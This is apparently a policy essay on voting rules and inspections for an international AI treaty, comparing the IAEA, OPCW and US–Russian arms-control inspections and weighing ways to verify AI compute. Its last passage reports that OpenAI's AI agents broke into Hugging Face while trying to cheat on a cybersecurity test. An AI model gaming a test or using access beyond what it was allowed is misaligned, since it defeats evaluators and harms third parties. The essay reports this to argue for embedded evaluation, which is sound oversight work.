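A higher voting quota raises decision costs, which are the time and bargaining it takes to get enough votes, but lowers exploitation costs, which are what a state loses when others outvote it (Posner and Sykes, 2014). Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) summarises scholarship on this trade-off, though it is a rough note that relies partly on language models.

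In the six-state council, raising the quota from 51 to 85 reduces the number of combinations of states that can pass a proposal from 30 to seven, out of 64 possible. A leading power might refuse to join because it has the most to lose from an unwelcome majority.

Blake and Payton, who studied about 300 organisations founded between 1944 and 2005, divide voting rules into three types. Unanimity gives every member a veto, majority voting gives members equal votes and few vetoes, and weighted voting gives members unequal votes and only some of them a veto. They found that security organisations were more likely than others to use unanimity. This fits the theory but does not prove that a security treaty needs unanimity. Both the IAEA and the OPCW can decide by majority.

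Zamora found in 1980 that organisations with weighted voting tended to require supermajorities for more decisions, and to set higher thresholds for them. He also thought that the least democratic agencies were the most efficient, and that they worked largely by consensus. But he attributed this partly to their narrow tasks and objective criteria, which threatened no member. A body that could stop an American or Chinese training run would not keep a narrow task or objective criteria for long.

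Forethought lists high compliance as a strength of unanimity and lower compliance as a weakness of weighted voting. Some of that difference may be misleading, because under unanimity states approve only what they are willing to do. They comply easily, but the rule has not made them do anything they opposed. A treaty with majority voting could have a worse compliance record and still restrain its members more.

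States can also protect themselves by limiting what the majority can decide. In the UN General Assembly, other states can outvote the United States and China, but most resolutions are only recommendations. An AI treaty could easily remove every veto in the same way without binding any state.

### Would a cap satisfy both sides?

Capping the leading powers' voting weight looks like a compromise. They would get more votes than anyone else, which should make joining attractive, but too few for a veto. If a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, the cap could be no more than one-third.

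Cutting a country's voting weight also cuts the total, so its share of the votes falls more slowly than its weight. If the treaty starts from the computing-power weights and cuts the American weight from 72 points to 30, the total falls from 100 to 58, and the United States keeps 52 per cent of the votes and its veto. Its weight has to fall to 12 points to bring its share down to 30 per cent. China, with its 10 points, would then have 25 per cent. The United States would have only slightly more votes than China, despite having seven times its computing power.

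Even then, the United States would barely lack a veto. The other states would have 70 per cent of the votes, just above the two-thirds they need, so the United States could block any decision with the help of one ally that had about 1.5 per cent of the world's computing power. A cap of 20 per cent for each leading power works better. States other than the leading powers would have 60 per cent, and the United States would need allies with more than 13 per cent of the votes to stop a proposal that China supported. But a cap that low would mostly remove the link between computing power and votes, and with it much of the reason to join.

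History suggests that the United States would resist. In 1976, when IMF members were planning a possible new governing council, Congress passed a law that is still in force. That law, *Vote against establishment of Council* (1976) in the U.S. Code, directs the American governor of the IMF to vote against the council if the United States would have a smaller vote there than in the IMF.

Powerful states have also accepted voting rules that give them no veto over some decisions. The United States holds 9.56 per cent of the votes in the International Development Association, the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries, according to the World Bank's *United States*. Amendments there generally need 80 per cent of the voting power, so the United States cannot block them alone. In the Council of the European Union, Germany for years had the same number of votes as France, Italy and the United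 Kingdom, despite its larger population, and none of them had a veto over ordinary legislation. But the EU kept unanimity for tax and security, so any member could still block decisions in those areas.

Large states have thus accepted a capped or modest share of the votes where being outvoted meant losing money or accepting an unwelcome regulation. A vote to send inspectors into a military data centre or to stop a national AI project would be a much greater loss. A treaty could set different rules for different decisions, with a veto for each leading power over the budget and amendments, the half rule for changes to the training ceiling, and a simple majority for inspections.

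## Majority votes on noncompliance at the IAEA and the OPCW

Two security organisations, the IAEA and the OPCW, already decide by majority vote whether a state has broken its obligations. The United States, China and Russia each have one vote and no veto in these bodies, and Russia and China have lost important votes in both. The two organisations' records are the best evidence of what a majority can do to a state that does not want to comply.

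### How the IAEA's Board makes a finding

Article XII.C of the IAEA's founding treaty, its 1956 Statute, sets out the procedure for noncompliance. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026) reprints the Statute. Inspectors report any noncompliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, a council of 35 states. If the Board finds a breach, it calls on the state to remedy it at once. It must also report the breach to all the agency's members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. If the state still does nothing within a reasonable time, the Board can cut off the agency's technical help and ask for the return of material and equipment. If the Board recommends it, the conference of all members can also suspend a persistent violator's membership rights by a two-thirds vote.

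Under Article VI, each Board member has one vote, and most decisions need a majority of those present and voting. Abstentions therefore don't count on either side. At least two-thirds of the Board, or 24 states, must be present, so preventing a meeting would take a boycott by twelve.

The strongest states still have an advantage because their seats are rarely in doubt. Each year the outgoing Board gives seats to the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, and to the most advanced member in any of eight regions not represented among those ten. Member states elect the other 22 Board members for two-year terms. A leading nuclear power can therefore expect to sit on the Board for every case, including one against itself, but it cannot stop the vote. An AI treaty could use the same formula to seat the states most advanced in AI without naming them, whereas MIRI's September draft gives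 permanent seats to five named countries.

The standard inspection agreement for states without nuclear weapons lets the Board report a state if inspectors cannot confirm that all the nuclear material has stayed out of weapons, so the Board does not have to prove that the state is building a bomb. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, explains that refusing to cooperate can itself be noncompliance. The negotiators wanted a standard that inspectors could meet in practice, because inspectors were unlikely ever to find a finished weapon. But Carlson thinks that the Board still needs evidence making diversion more likely than not, and that it must seriously consider any reasonable explanation.

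A similar standard would help an AI agency a great deal. In the Nevada warehouse example, a government that turned inspectors away would give the majority a reason to find it noncompliant, whatever was inside the building.

### Two thresholds at the OPCW

Condemning a state is harder at the OPCW than at the IAEA. Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires two-thirds of all members of the 41-seat Executive Council, or 28 votes, for decisions of substance. Abstaining or staying away therefore has the same effect as voting against, and any 14 members can block a decision by withholding support. The Conference of all parties first seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by two-thirds of those present and voting.

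Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, any party may request a challenge inspection of any place under another party's control. The request goes to the Council and the Director-General at the same time, and the Director-General starts preparing the inspection as soon as the request meets the formal requirements. The inspected state gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team reaches its border.

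The Council has 12 hours to stop the inspection. To do so, three-quarters of all its members, or 31 states, must vote against it on the ground that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in the decision. If both sit on the Council, 39 members can vote, and the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of them do not vote to stop it. The inspection team would be preparing to travel in the meantime.

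The host may shield sensitive equipment and secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and may offer other ways to show that it is complying. It can also refuse to admit an observer from the accusing state. But the inspectors' final report, which goes to every party, describes how far the host cooperated. The Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right. If it finds abuse, it can consider making the accuser pay part of the cost of the inspection.

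In the convention's first 25 years, no party used this procedure. An accuser has to reveal some of what its intelligence services know, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused can claim a clean record. The reverse vote prevents the Council from blocking an inspection, but a state still has to be willing to request one.

### The IAEA's findings since 1991

By 2022 the IAEA had reported six states for noncompliance, according to Carlson. It reported North Korea a second time in 2003 and Iran a second time in 2026.

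| State | Year | What the Security Council did |
|---|---|---|
| Iraq | 1991 | Condemned the breach; it had already imposed inspections after the Gulf War |
| Romania | 1992 | Nothing; a new government had itself revealed the old one's breach |
| North Korea | 1993, again in 2003 | Called on it in 1993 to comply and to stay in the NPT; no sanctions until its 2006 nuclear test |
| Libya | 2004 | Welcomed its decision to give up its weapons programmes |
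| Iran | Found 2005, reported 2006 | Ordered it to halt certain nuclear work, then imposed sanctions |
| Syria | 2011 | Nothing |
| Iran | Found 2025, reported 2026 | Held a meeting, after a dispute over whether it could |

Romania and Libya had already decided to disclose their violations, and Iraq had just lost a war. The vote mattered most in the other cases, where the government denied the charge and could resist.

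When the Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005, Russia and China abstained. In February 2006 they voted with the majority to report Iran to the Security Council. The Council then demanded that Iran halt some of its nuclear activities and, when Iran did not, imposed sanctions in a series of resolutions (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026). In 2011 Russia and China voted against reporting Syria over a building that Israel had bombed and that the agency thought was very likely a reactor. The Board reported Syria anyway, but the Security Council took no action. Both reports had majority support on the Board. The difference was the position of Russia and China, which have a veto in the Security Council but not on the Board.

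### Iran's second referral, step by step

The second Iranian case began with traces of uranium that inspectors found at places Iran had never declared. The investigation dates to 2018 and at first covered three locations. The Iran Primer's *IAEA Board of Governors Censures Iran* reports that questions about two of them were still open in June 2024, when the Board censured Iran for not cooperating. Only Russia and China voted against the censure.

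On 31 May 2025 the agency sent its members a highly critical report. On 12 June the Board found that Iran's failures since 2019 to explain undeclared material and activities amounted to noncompliance. Nineteen states voted in favour, eleven abstained, and Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, according to a report on MyJoyOnline. The Saudi Gazette reported that two members did not vote.

The Board did not yet report the case to the UN Security Council. The Statute requires it to report noncompliance but sets no deadline, and the resolution left the timing for later. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the day after the resolution, and the United States soon joined in. The IAEA withdrew all its inspectors by the end of the month. Iran suspended cooperation and later let inspectors visit only some of the undamaged sites. In September 2025, UN sanctions that the Security Council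 had suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force through snapback, although Russia and China deny that this was legally valid.

A second war followed in February 2026. That June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors check it. On 9 September the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, with 23 members in favour, Russia, China and Niger against, and eight abstaining, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (Murphy, 2026). The remaining member could not vote because it was behind on its contributions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council*. Under the Statute, a member that owes two years' contributions or more loses its vote unless the conference of members excuses it.

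According to bne IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026), the resolution asked the Director General to send it to the Security Council, along with two earlier resolutions and his latest report. Nearly fifteen months had passed since the finding. A delay like this gives the accused government time to settle, but also time to finish whatever it is hiding. In the Nevada example, a secret training run a hundred times over the legal limit took about four months.

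| Board vote on Iran | For | Against | Abstained | Share of votes cast | Share of all 35 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Censure, June 2024 | 20 | 2 | 12 | 91% | 57% |
| Noncompliance finding, June 2025 | 19 | 3 | 11 | 86% | 54% |
| Report to the Security Council, September 2026 | 23 | 3 | 8 | 88% | 66% |

All three resolutions passed easily, but none would have passed under the OPCW Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members. On a 35-member board that is 24 votes, so even the 2026 referral would have failed by one vote. Few states voted against the resolutions, but about a quarter to a third of the Board abstained. If an AI agency had to judge the United States or China, many governments would have trade or security reasons to avoid taking sides. Their abstentions would help the accused state under the OPCW Council's rule but not under the IAEA's.

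### What the Security Council did next

The Security Council was already deadlocked when the referral arrived. Russia and China say the old sanctions have expired, so they see no reason to revive the committee that supervises them. The United Nations' *10168th Meeting (PM)* records that in June the members could meet on the subject only after voting 11 to 2 to adopt the agenda, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. Liberia's representative complained that the Council had let "competing legal interpretations" replace shared responsibility. Massoud (2026) reports in *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight-month deadlock* that by August the dispute had kept the Council from agreeing on chairs for its committees for more than seven months.

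*Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the two countries opposed a new push to reactivate the committee the day after the IAEA vote. A week later they vetoed a US proposal to extend the sanctions-monitoring experts' mandate, which was due to end on 26 September. The vote was 11 in favour and two against, with two abstentions, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). Russia argued that the Council had finished with the Iranian nuclear question in October 2025. The American delegation replied that the two countries wanted to "stifle reporting that implicates their own activities". If so, the veto protected Russia and China as well as Iran.

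The Security Council discussed the IAEA's report on 27 October. Russia and China again objected to the agenda, and again they lost by 11 votes to two with two abstentions, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). The American proposal had failed on 17 September with the same vote count, but the veto does not apply to procedural votes. Russia and China therefore could not keep the subject off the agenda, though they could still block any action on it.

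Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the October meeting that, except at the Bushehr power plant, Iran had still not given inspectors what they needed to verify its declared material, including 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. NDTV's *UN Nuclear Watchdog Chief Urges Iran To Grant Access* says the referral is widely seen as symbolic because of the Russian and Chinese vetoes. Neither account mentions any decision beyond the adoption of the agenda.

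Iran is an unusually hard case. Two of the states demanding access had bombed the sites they wanted inspected, and one of those states was still exchanging fire with Iran in the week of the referral. Iran's president said in September that his country would accept verification, but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. The majority in Vienna had formally recorded the breach and kept the issue under discussion for more than a year, but had not gotten inspectors into any of the bombed facilities.

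### How the OPCW got around a veto

The OPCW's majority has been more inventive. Until late 2017, a joint UN-OPCW team had a mandate to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the mandate's renewal in the Security Council. The United Kingdom and other states then called a special session of the OPCW's Conference, where Russia had one vote, like every other member.

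| Year | Who decided | Decision | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Conference, two-thirds of votes cast | The OPCW's staff may identify who used chemical weapons in Syria | A new team blamed the Syrian air force for attacks in 2017 |
| 2020 | Council, two-thirds of all members | Syria must stop using chemical weapons, declare what it kept and cooperate | Syria did not carry out the demands |
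| 2021 | Conference, two-thirds of votes cast | Syria may not vote, sit on the Council or hold office | Syria lost those rights but kept its obligations |
| 2023 | Conference, by election | Russia does not get a new term on the Council | Russia lost its Council vote and kept its Conference vote |

The 2018 decision restored much of what the veto had taken away. This was possible because the OPCW's members could supply the trained staff, money and mandate needed to establish facts, without relying on the Security Council. A similar fallback could protect an AI treaty if its members had the power to set up an investigation themselves.

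The 2020 decision was a formal demand under Article VIII of the convention. According to HSToday, an American security news site, the Council concluded that Syria had failed to declare and destroy its whole stockpile. Investigators could not see the hidden weapons, so the Council inferred their existence from Syria's chemical attacks, which investigators could prove. When Syria did not meet the demands, the Conference suspended some of the country's rights, the first time it had done this to any party.

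Losing those rights did not make Bashar al-Assad's government open its chemical weapons stores to inspectors. The inspectors got a new chance to find what remained only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the votes had given them a record to work from.

Russia's loss of its seat on the OPCW's Council is the closest that either organisation has come to punishing a permanent member of the Security Council. Regional groups fill the OPCW's Council, which has no permanent seats. Russia had long held a seat, but in November 2023, more than a year and a half after invading Ukraine, it competed with its neighbours for one and lost. The parties could vote Russia out without making a finding against it or giving a reason. This makes elections a quick sanction, but not a very precise one, because a government can lose a seat for any reason that influences voters.

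### How majorities have treated leading powers

Neither organisation has formally found a permanent member of the Security Council in noncompliance. The IAEA has had fewer chances to do so, because it inspects the five nuclear-weapon states only where they allow it. But the OPCW has had a clear chance, because the Chemical Weapons Convention applies the same duties to all its members, and the United States and Russia were plainly late in meeting at least one of them.

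Every party with a chemical arsenal had to destroy it, and the convention allowed no extension beyond 29 April 2012. The two countries with the largest stockpiles, Russia and the United States, missed that date and finished in 2017 and 2023. In December 2011, when both were expected to be late, the Conference decided over Iran's objection that late states should finish the work and submit to extra reporting, without calling them noncompliant. There was a good case for this leniency, since both countries were destroying their weapons under inspection and a formal finding would not have sped up the work. But the decision also meant that a fixed deadline became negotiable when the strongest parties missed it.

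Russia has also faced accusations of using chemical weapons. After the poisonings of the former spy Sergei Skripal in England in 2018 and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia in 2020, laboratories working for the OPCW confirmed the use of a Novichok-type nerve agent. In 2021, 45 parties questioned Russia under Article IX, which gives a state ten days to answer. Russia denied responsibility and replied with questions of its own. None of the 45 asked for a challenge inspection, even though the voting rule would have made one very hard to block.

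A week after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the IAEA Board deplored Russia's actions and called on it to stop all actions against nuclear sites there. Russia and China voted against the resolution. Later that year the Board told Russia to end its activities at the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant, the largest in Europe, which Russian forces had seized. Russia admitted a team of IAEA experts in September 2022 but kept control of the plant. The resolutions did not find that Russia had broken a safeguards agreement, and the agreement covering the plant was with Ukraine.

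The wording of resolutions can soften as their subject becomes routine. In September 2025 the IAEA's General Conference passed a resolution on nuclear safety, which the Center for Nonproliferation Studies reprints. It takes note of the "five principles" Grossi had proposed for protecting Zaporizhzhia, but its paragraphs on war and nuclear safety do not mention that the Russian army was there.

A leading power can also benefit from majority voting. José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the OPCW's first Director-General, and the members reappointed him without opposition in 2000. Two years later the United States accused him of bad management and of acting without consulting governments. Bustani said the real reason was his attempt to bring Iraq into the convention. Iraq's membership would have sent OPCW inspectors to Baghdad while the American government was preparing the case for war.

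In March 2002 the United States asked the OPCW's Executive Council to declare no confidence in Bustani, the Director-General. The motion fell short of two-thirds of all members. In April the United States took the matter to a special session of the Conference, where only votes cast counted, and won while a large share of members abstained. It paid more than a fifth of the organisation's budget, and many delegates worried about losing that money. The convention contains no procedure for dismissing a Director-General. In 2003 the tribunal that hears OPCW staff disputes ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded Bustani compensation, but by then he had a successor.

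Not counting abstentions makes it easier to act against a leading power, but it also made it easier for a leading power to remove an inconvenient official. An AI treaty could allow findings by a majority of votes cast, but require two-thirds of all members, and a stated cause that a court could review, to remove the Director-General before the end of a fixed term. The United States would have failed to dismiss Bustani under such a rule.

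### Is a majority finding just politics?

States that lose these votes nearly always say the majority is using a technical body for political ends. Iran's ambassador in Vienna called the September 2026 resolution a "political tool" that had ruined confidence in the agency's impartiality. Iran, Russia and China said in a joint statement that it had no legal basis and risked politicising a technical question. Iran's mission has since said the Board's resolutions were "adopted by abuse of process", according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran lashes out at IAEA BoG's "flawed resolutions*.

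This complaint is strongest on unequal treatment. Iran's representative told the Security Council that it shielded the aggressor and criticised the victim. The United States, which had bombed sites under IAEA inspection, helped write the resolution and voted on it. In a later statement to the Board, Iran, China and Russia said full inspections would require an end to the attacks and assurances against new ones, according to *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’* by Al-Manar, the television station of the Lebanese movement Hezbollah.

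Earlier cases also raise doubts about the Board's consistency. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium, some of it close to weapons grade. The Board expressed serious concern but made no noncompliance finding. The small quantity and South Korea's cooperation may justify the difference, but South Korea was also an American ally. Carlson points out that the IAEA has never settled on definitions of "diversion" and "non-compliance". This lets the Board handle complicated cases flexibly, but he warns that it could damage the system's credibility.

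The sponsors reply that Iran's duties are not optional. In a November 2025 statement, the United States and its three European partners said they had explained an earlier draft to other Board members and asked for their views (UK government, *NPT safeguards agreement with Iran*, 2025). They also wanted the text made public. In September 2026, the United States ambassador said that going to the Security Council was needed to hold Iran to its obligations.

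The sponsors have the better argument on the original finding. The finding rested on years of inspectors' work and on uranium traces that Iran had not explained, and the Board adopted it the day before the bombing began. Attacks in June 2025 cannot excuse failures that went back to 2019. Iran's complaint is stronger against the later demands for access to damaged sites, where inspectors might have been in danger, but that complaint would not justify refusing to say how much enriched uranium survived.

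An AI treaty could remove some grounds for the charge by defining noncompliance in advance. Exceeding a numerical limit on training, hiding a cluster above a certain size and refusing an approved inspection are easier to define than diversion. The treaty could also bar both the accuser and the accused from voting on a finding, as the reverse vote does. That would leave thirteen states to judge a Chinese complaint against the United States in MIRI's council of fifteen, but none in its council of two.

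### A finding against the United States or China

Under either organisation's rules, other states could outvote a leading AI power and declare it in breach. Changing the consequences of such a finding would matter more than changing the voting rule. The IAEA can withdraw technical assistance, which would mean little to a country that supplies such assistance to others. North Korea left the agency in 1994, days after the Board cut off most of the country's aid. The OPCW can take away a state's vote and its right to hold office, but Russia has shown that a large state can manage without a seat on the Executive Council. Both bodies refer their most serious cases to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China have vetoes.

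A treaty that referred its cases to the UN Security Council would bring back the veto it had removed from its own council. To avoid this, the parties would have to agree beforehand on penalties they could impose themselves, such as ending sales of chips, equipment or computing services to the offender. A majority could then do more than publish a finding, but only if enough parties were willing to bear the cost of cutting off trade with a very large economy.

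The procedure would also have to be much faster. The IAEA took seven years from the start of its investigation in Iran to reach a finding of noncompliance, and more than another year to make the referral. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention can begin within days, which suits AI better, but the convention sets no similar deadline for the finding.

A majority vote on noncompliance does not work against a state that never joined the treaty. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, so the IAEA inspects only the facilities covered by its separate agreements with them, and the Board cannot find that their weapons violate the NPT. An AI agency could gather and publish evidence about a power that had not joined, but it could not hold that power to the training limit.

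The IAEA's founders made sure that no single power could prevent the agency from starting work. The Statute needed 18 ratifications to take effect, including at least three from a list of five states: Canada, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States. An AI treaty could require ratification by three of the five states with the most computing power. Neither the United States nor China could then keep it from taking effect.

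## Inspecting the strongest states on equal terms

A majority can judge a violation only after someone discovers it, and governments usually try to hide their violations. Most security treaties therefore rely on inspectors, but powerful states have accepted them on very different terms. The nuclear-weapon states let the IAEA into civilian sites they choose. The United States and Russia used to inspect each other's missile bases. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, every party declares its weapons and plants and admits inspectors under the same rules.

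### Inspection by invitation

Nuclear-weapon states accept IAEA inspections under voluntary-offer agreements. The American agreement has been in force since 1980 and the Chinese one since 1989. Each government draws up a list of civilian sites, the agency picks a few to inspect, and the government can later remove a site. The American list has included more than 200 facilities, but the agency has inspected only a handful at a time because it spends most of its inspection budget on states that have renounced nuclear weapons.

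The offers began as a response to West Germany and Japan, which feared in the 1960s that inspectors would expose the secrets of their civilian nuclear industries but not those of their American competitors. In December 1967 President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American plants too, except those with direct national security significance. This spread some of the burden of inspection, but the inspections don't enforce any limit on American bomb-making, because the NPT doesn't set one. The same arrangement would fail in an AI treaty that did limit the leading powers. If Washington and Beijing could choose which data centres to open, either could carry out a forbidden training run in one it kept closed.

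### Americans and Russians at each other's bases

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. START, signed in 1991, and New START, signed in 2010, limited the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons. All three gave each side a yearly quota of inspections on the other's territory.

| Treaty | Years of inspections | Yearly quota for each side | Total |
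|---|---|---|---|
| INF | 1988–2001 | 20 short-notice visits for three years, 15 for the next five, then 10 for five | Up to 185 short-notice visits by each side |
| START | 1995–2009 | 15 to check declared data and 10 to count warheads, besides other kinds | More than 600 by the United States, more than 400 by Russia |
| New START | 2011–2020 | 18 | 328 by the two sides together |

New START let a host country prove how many warheads a missile carried while hiding nearly everything else, including the warheads' design. Inspectors named the base they would visit only after they had arrived in the country. At the base they chose a missile, the host covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered objects. The two countries' quotas came to 36 visits a year, or 324 over nine years, and both countries used nearly all of theirs every year.

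The two governments stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States wanted to resume them in 2022, Russia refused, arguing that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to travel. The United States declared Russia in noncompliance in January 2023, and a month later President Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation. The treaty had no council that could impose a penalty, so the United States responded mainly by withholding inspections and data. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor in force.

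For nine years, New START made two nuclear powers open their most sensitive bases to each other, a level of access the IAEA has never obtained. But the arrangement depended only on each side's wish to keep inspecting the other, and the war in Ukraine ended that. China was not a party to any of the three treaties and has never let foreign inspectors count its warheads.

### The chemical rule and its American exception

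Of the treaties in force today, the Chemical Weapons Convention comes closest to symmetric inspection. A new party has 30 days to declare any chemical weapons. OPCW inspectors check the declaration, then stay at the destruction plants while they operate. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical agents and the United States about 28,000, together more than nine-tenths of the total declared by all states. Both countries finished years late, but they destroyed all their declared stocks in front of international inspectors. The OPCW also visits about 240 ordinary chemical plants in a normal year, including plants in the United States and China.

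The rules have not faced their hardest test, because no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years. A law that Congress passed in 1998 to carry out the convention lets the US president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security. It also forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad. The convention contains no such exceptions, so a refusal would violate it, but the inspectors would still be kept out. An AI treaty could guard against this by accepting a state's ratification only after the state has passed a law giving inspectors full access.

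### What inspectors would examine at an AI developer

Inspectors would want to know how many AI chips a developer has, where they are, what they have been computing and how the resulting models behave. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides inspection into checking the work a state declares and looking for undeclared work. For declared work, inspectors confirm that the developer trained a model with the code and data it declared, and that the model passes any required tests. Undeclared work could run in the spare hours of a known data centre or on chips in a hidden one.

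Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of evidence. The first is a set of security features inside the chips. Two more use separate devices: taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure such things as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence services. In principle, any one layer could expose a breach if the other five failed. Their early working paper draws on 18 expert interviews but has not been formally peer reviewed.

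An earlier survey, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), covers much of the same ground and rates verification methods by how soon governments could use them. The two papers broadly agree on which methods are ready.

| What inspectors examine | Method | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | Count the chips in declared data centres and install cameras to see that none leave | Possible now, with access to the buildings |
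| Data passing between chips | Network taps that both sides have vetted | Needs development; the strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Training records | Power sensors, and a second run of part of the declared work | Unsolved technical problems; needs computers that both sides trust |
| Model behaviour | Tests in a sealed computing environment that hides the model from the tester | Simple versions seemed close in 2024, but existing chips may not withstand attack by a state |
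| Staff | Interviews and whistleblower programmes | Possible now, with unclear effectiveness |

Scher and Thiergart thought in 2024 that engineers could design and test one tamper-resistant device for existing chips in less than two years, but they expected the vast majority of methods to need years of research first. Baker and colleagues add that until that research makes substantial progress, a determined state could probably get around the chip features and external devices.

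A treaty that has to start soon would therefore need to rely on human inspectors with access to buildings. Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often make up for missing technology. They would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips, whereas a developer could spread one training run over many modest sites. Even a site with 5,000 chips might need monitoring, since a developer could combine several of them.

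### Accounting for every chip-hour

Counting chips does not show what they are used for, since a developer can use the same chip to answer customers' questions one day and train a banned model the next. Scher and Thiergart's main solution is compute accounting. The developer logs its chips' work, inspectors check the log, and the developer must then show that the unexplained time is too short for a violation.

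A low limit leaves inspectors little room for error. Suppose a declared data centre has 10,000 Nvidia H100s, which supply 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. On the assumptions behind MIRI's November draft, a single run would reach the ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in about 280,000 chip-hours, or 4 per cent of that total. If inspectors could account for 95 per cent of the chip-hours, the remainder would still be enough for a run over the limit. The developer could also offer an innocent explanation for the gap, because chips do break down, wait for work and run below full speed.

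Inspectors could test the log by choosing some of the declared work and rerunning it to see whether the results match. They would need the developer's code and data, so the rerun would have to take place in a data centre that both sides trusted not to leak. Scher and Thiergart call this "a tall order". Power meters reveal less, but they can show that supposedly idle chips were busy. Baker and colleagues list two research problems that must be solved first: estimating how much power an accurately declared job should use, and recognising code written to deceive inspectors who rerun only part of a job.

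A higher limit would be much easier to verify. At 10^26 FLOP, the developer would have to hide almost four months of the entire data centre's work. Baker and colleagues designed their six layers for activity on roughly that scale, with thousands of chips running for several months. Treaty negotiators therefore have to choose between a low limit that inspectors may not be able to check and a higher one that lets developers build more capable models.

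### Equal rules, unequal burdens

The American and Russian arsenals were similar in size, so equal inspection quotas gave each side a similar view of the other. But the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China. Suppose the United States has 70 large data centres and China has 10.

If inspectors visit every site once a year, the United States receives seven visits for every one that China receives. It also has more frontier developers, so more of its companies have to open their records and let their staff talk to inspectors. An American government could reasonably object that treating every site the same mostly exposes Americans.

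Under equal quotas, China would be the side with reason to complain. If each country made 20 visits a year, evenly spaced and to randomly chosen sites, about seven would fall within a forbidden run lasting four months at one site. American inspectors, going to a different Chinese site each time, would have a 70 per cent chance of reaching the right one, compared with 10 per cent for Chinese inspectors in the United States. Good intelligence would improve both figures, but the country with more sites would still find it easier to hide something.

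A fairer rule would aim for an equal chance of detecting violations in each state and let the number of visits differ. The United States would then host far more inspectors because it owns most of the chips.

The same inspection could also reveal more valuable information in one country than in another. Leading American companies keep their best models and training methods secret, while many Chinese developers publish their models' weights (the numbers that training produces), so an inspector would learn less that was new from the Chinese developers. But a chip inventory could embarrass China more, because it could expose smuggled chips. Interviews would also be unequal if engineers in one country took a greater risk by speaking frankly to foreigners.

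### Secrets an inspector can remember

Governments have good reason to suspect inspectors of spying. In January 1999 American officials admitted that US intelligence officers had worked under cover in the UN teams looking for Iraq's banned weapons. An AI inspector would learn even more that a rival could use. Inspectors can count covered warheads without learning how to build one, but an expert who sees an efficient training method can remember it and describe it to a rival developer. That rival could then train a better model with the same chips, so the inspection would speed up the race that the treaty was supposed to slow down.

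Under managed access, the host shows inspectors what they need to see and covers the rest, as at the missile bases. Scher and Thiergart describe a promising version for data centres. The operator gives a group of, say, 128 chips fast connections to one another but only a slow connection to the outside. That connection is fast enough to send answers to users but too slow for the group to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code, and the technology needs only small changes. They would have to keep monitoring the cables, since someone could replace them after an inspection.

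Another remedy is confidential computation. The developer loads a model and the inspectors load a test into a sealed environment that runs only code both sides have approved. The inspectors receive the result, and neither side sees the other's secrets. This protects the model well if the hardware is sound, but one of the rivals, or a company in its territory, probably made it. Each rival would have to convince the other that hardware from its side had no backdoor.

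Mixed teams are the oldest protection. An American and a Chinese inspector who examine the same site can stop each other from inventing evidence, though not from remembering what they see. MIRI's November draft requires both to approve a training run. An international staff like the OPCW's could keep the governments with the most at stake out of a visit, but it would have to recruit people who understand frontier training, and most of them work for the companies or countries under inspection.

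Baker and colleagues would limit inspection to large-scale computing, which spares most companies, and would require several parties to approve any use of a monitoring device to enforce the rules. These measures can make the likely leak smaller, but they don't remove the objection entirely. Each government would still have to weigh the leak against the danger of not knowing what its rival was training.

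### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Two American companies have been trying a private form of inspection. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring independent evaluators into the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. In July, its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. By the same reasoning, treaty inspectors would need to see training as well as the finished model.

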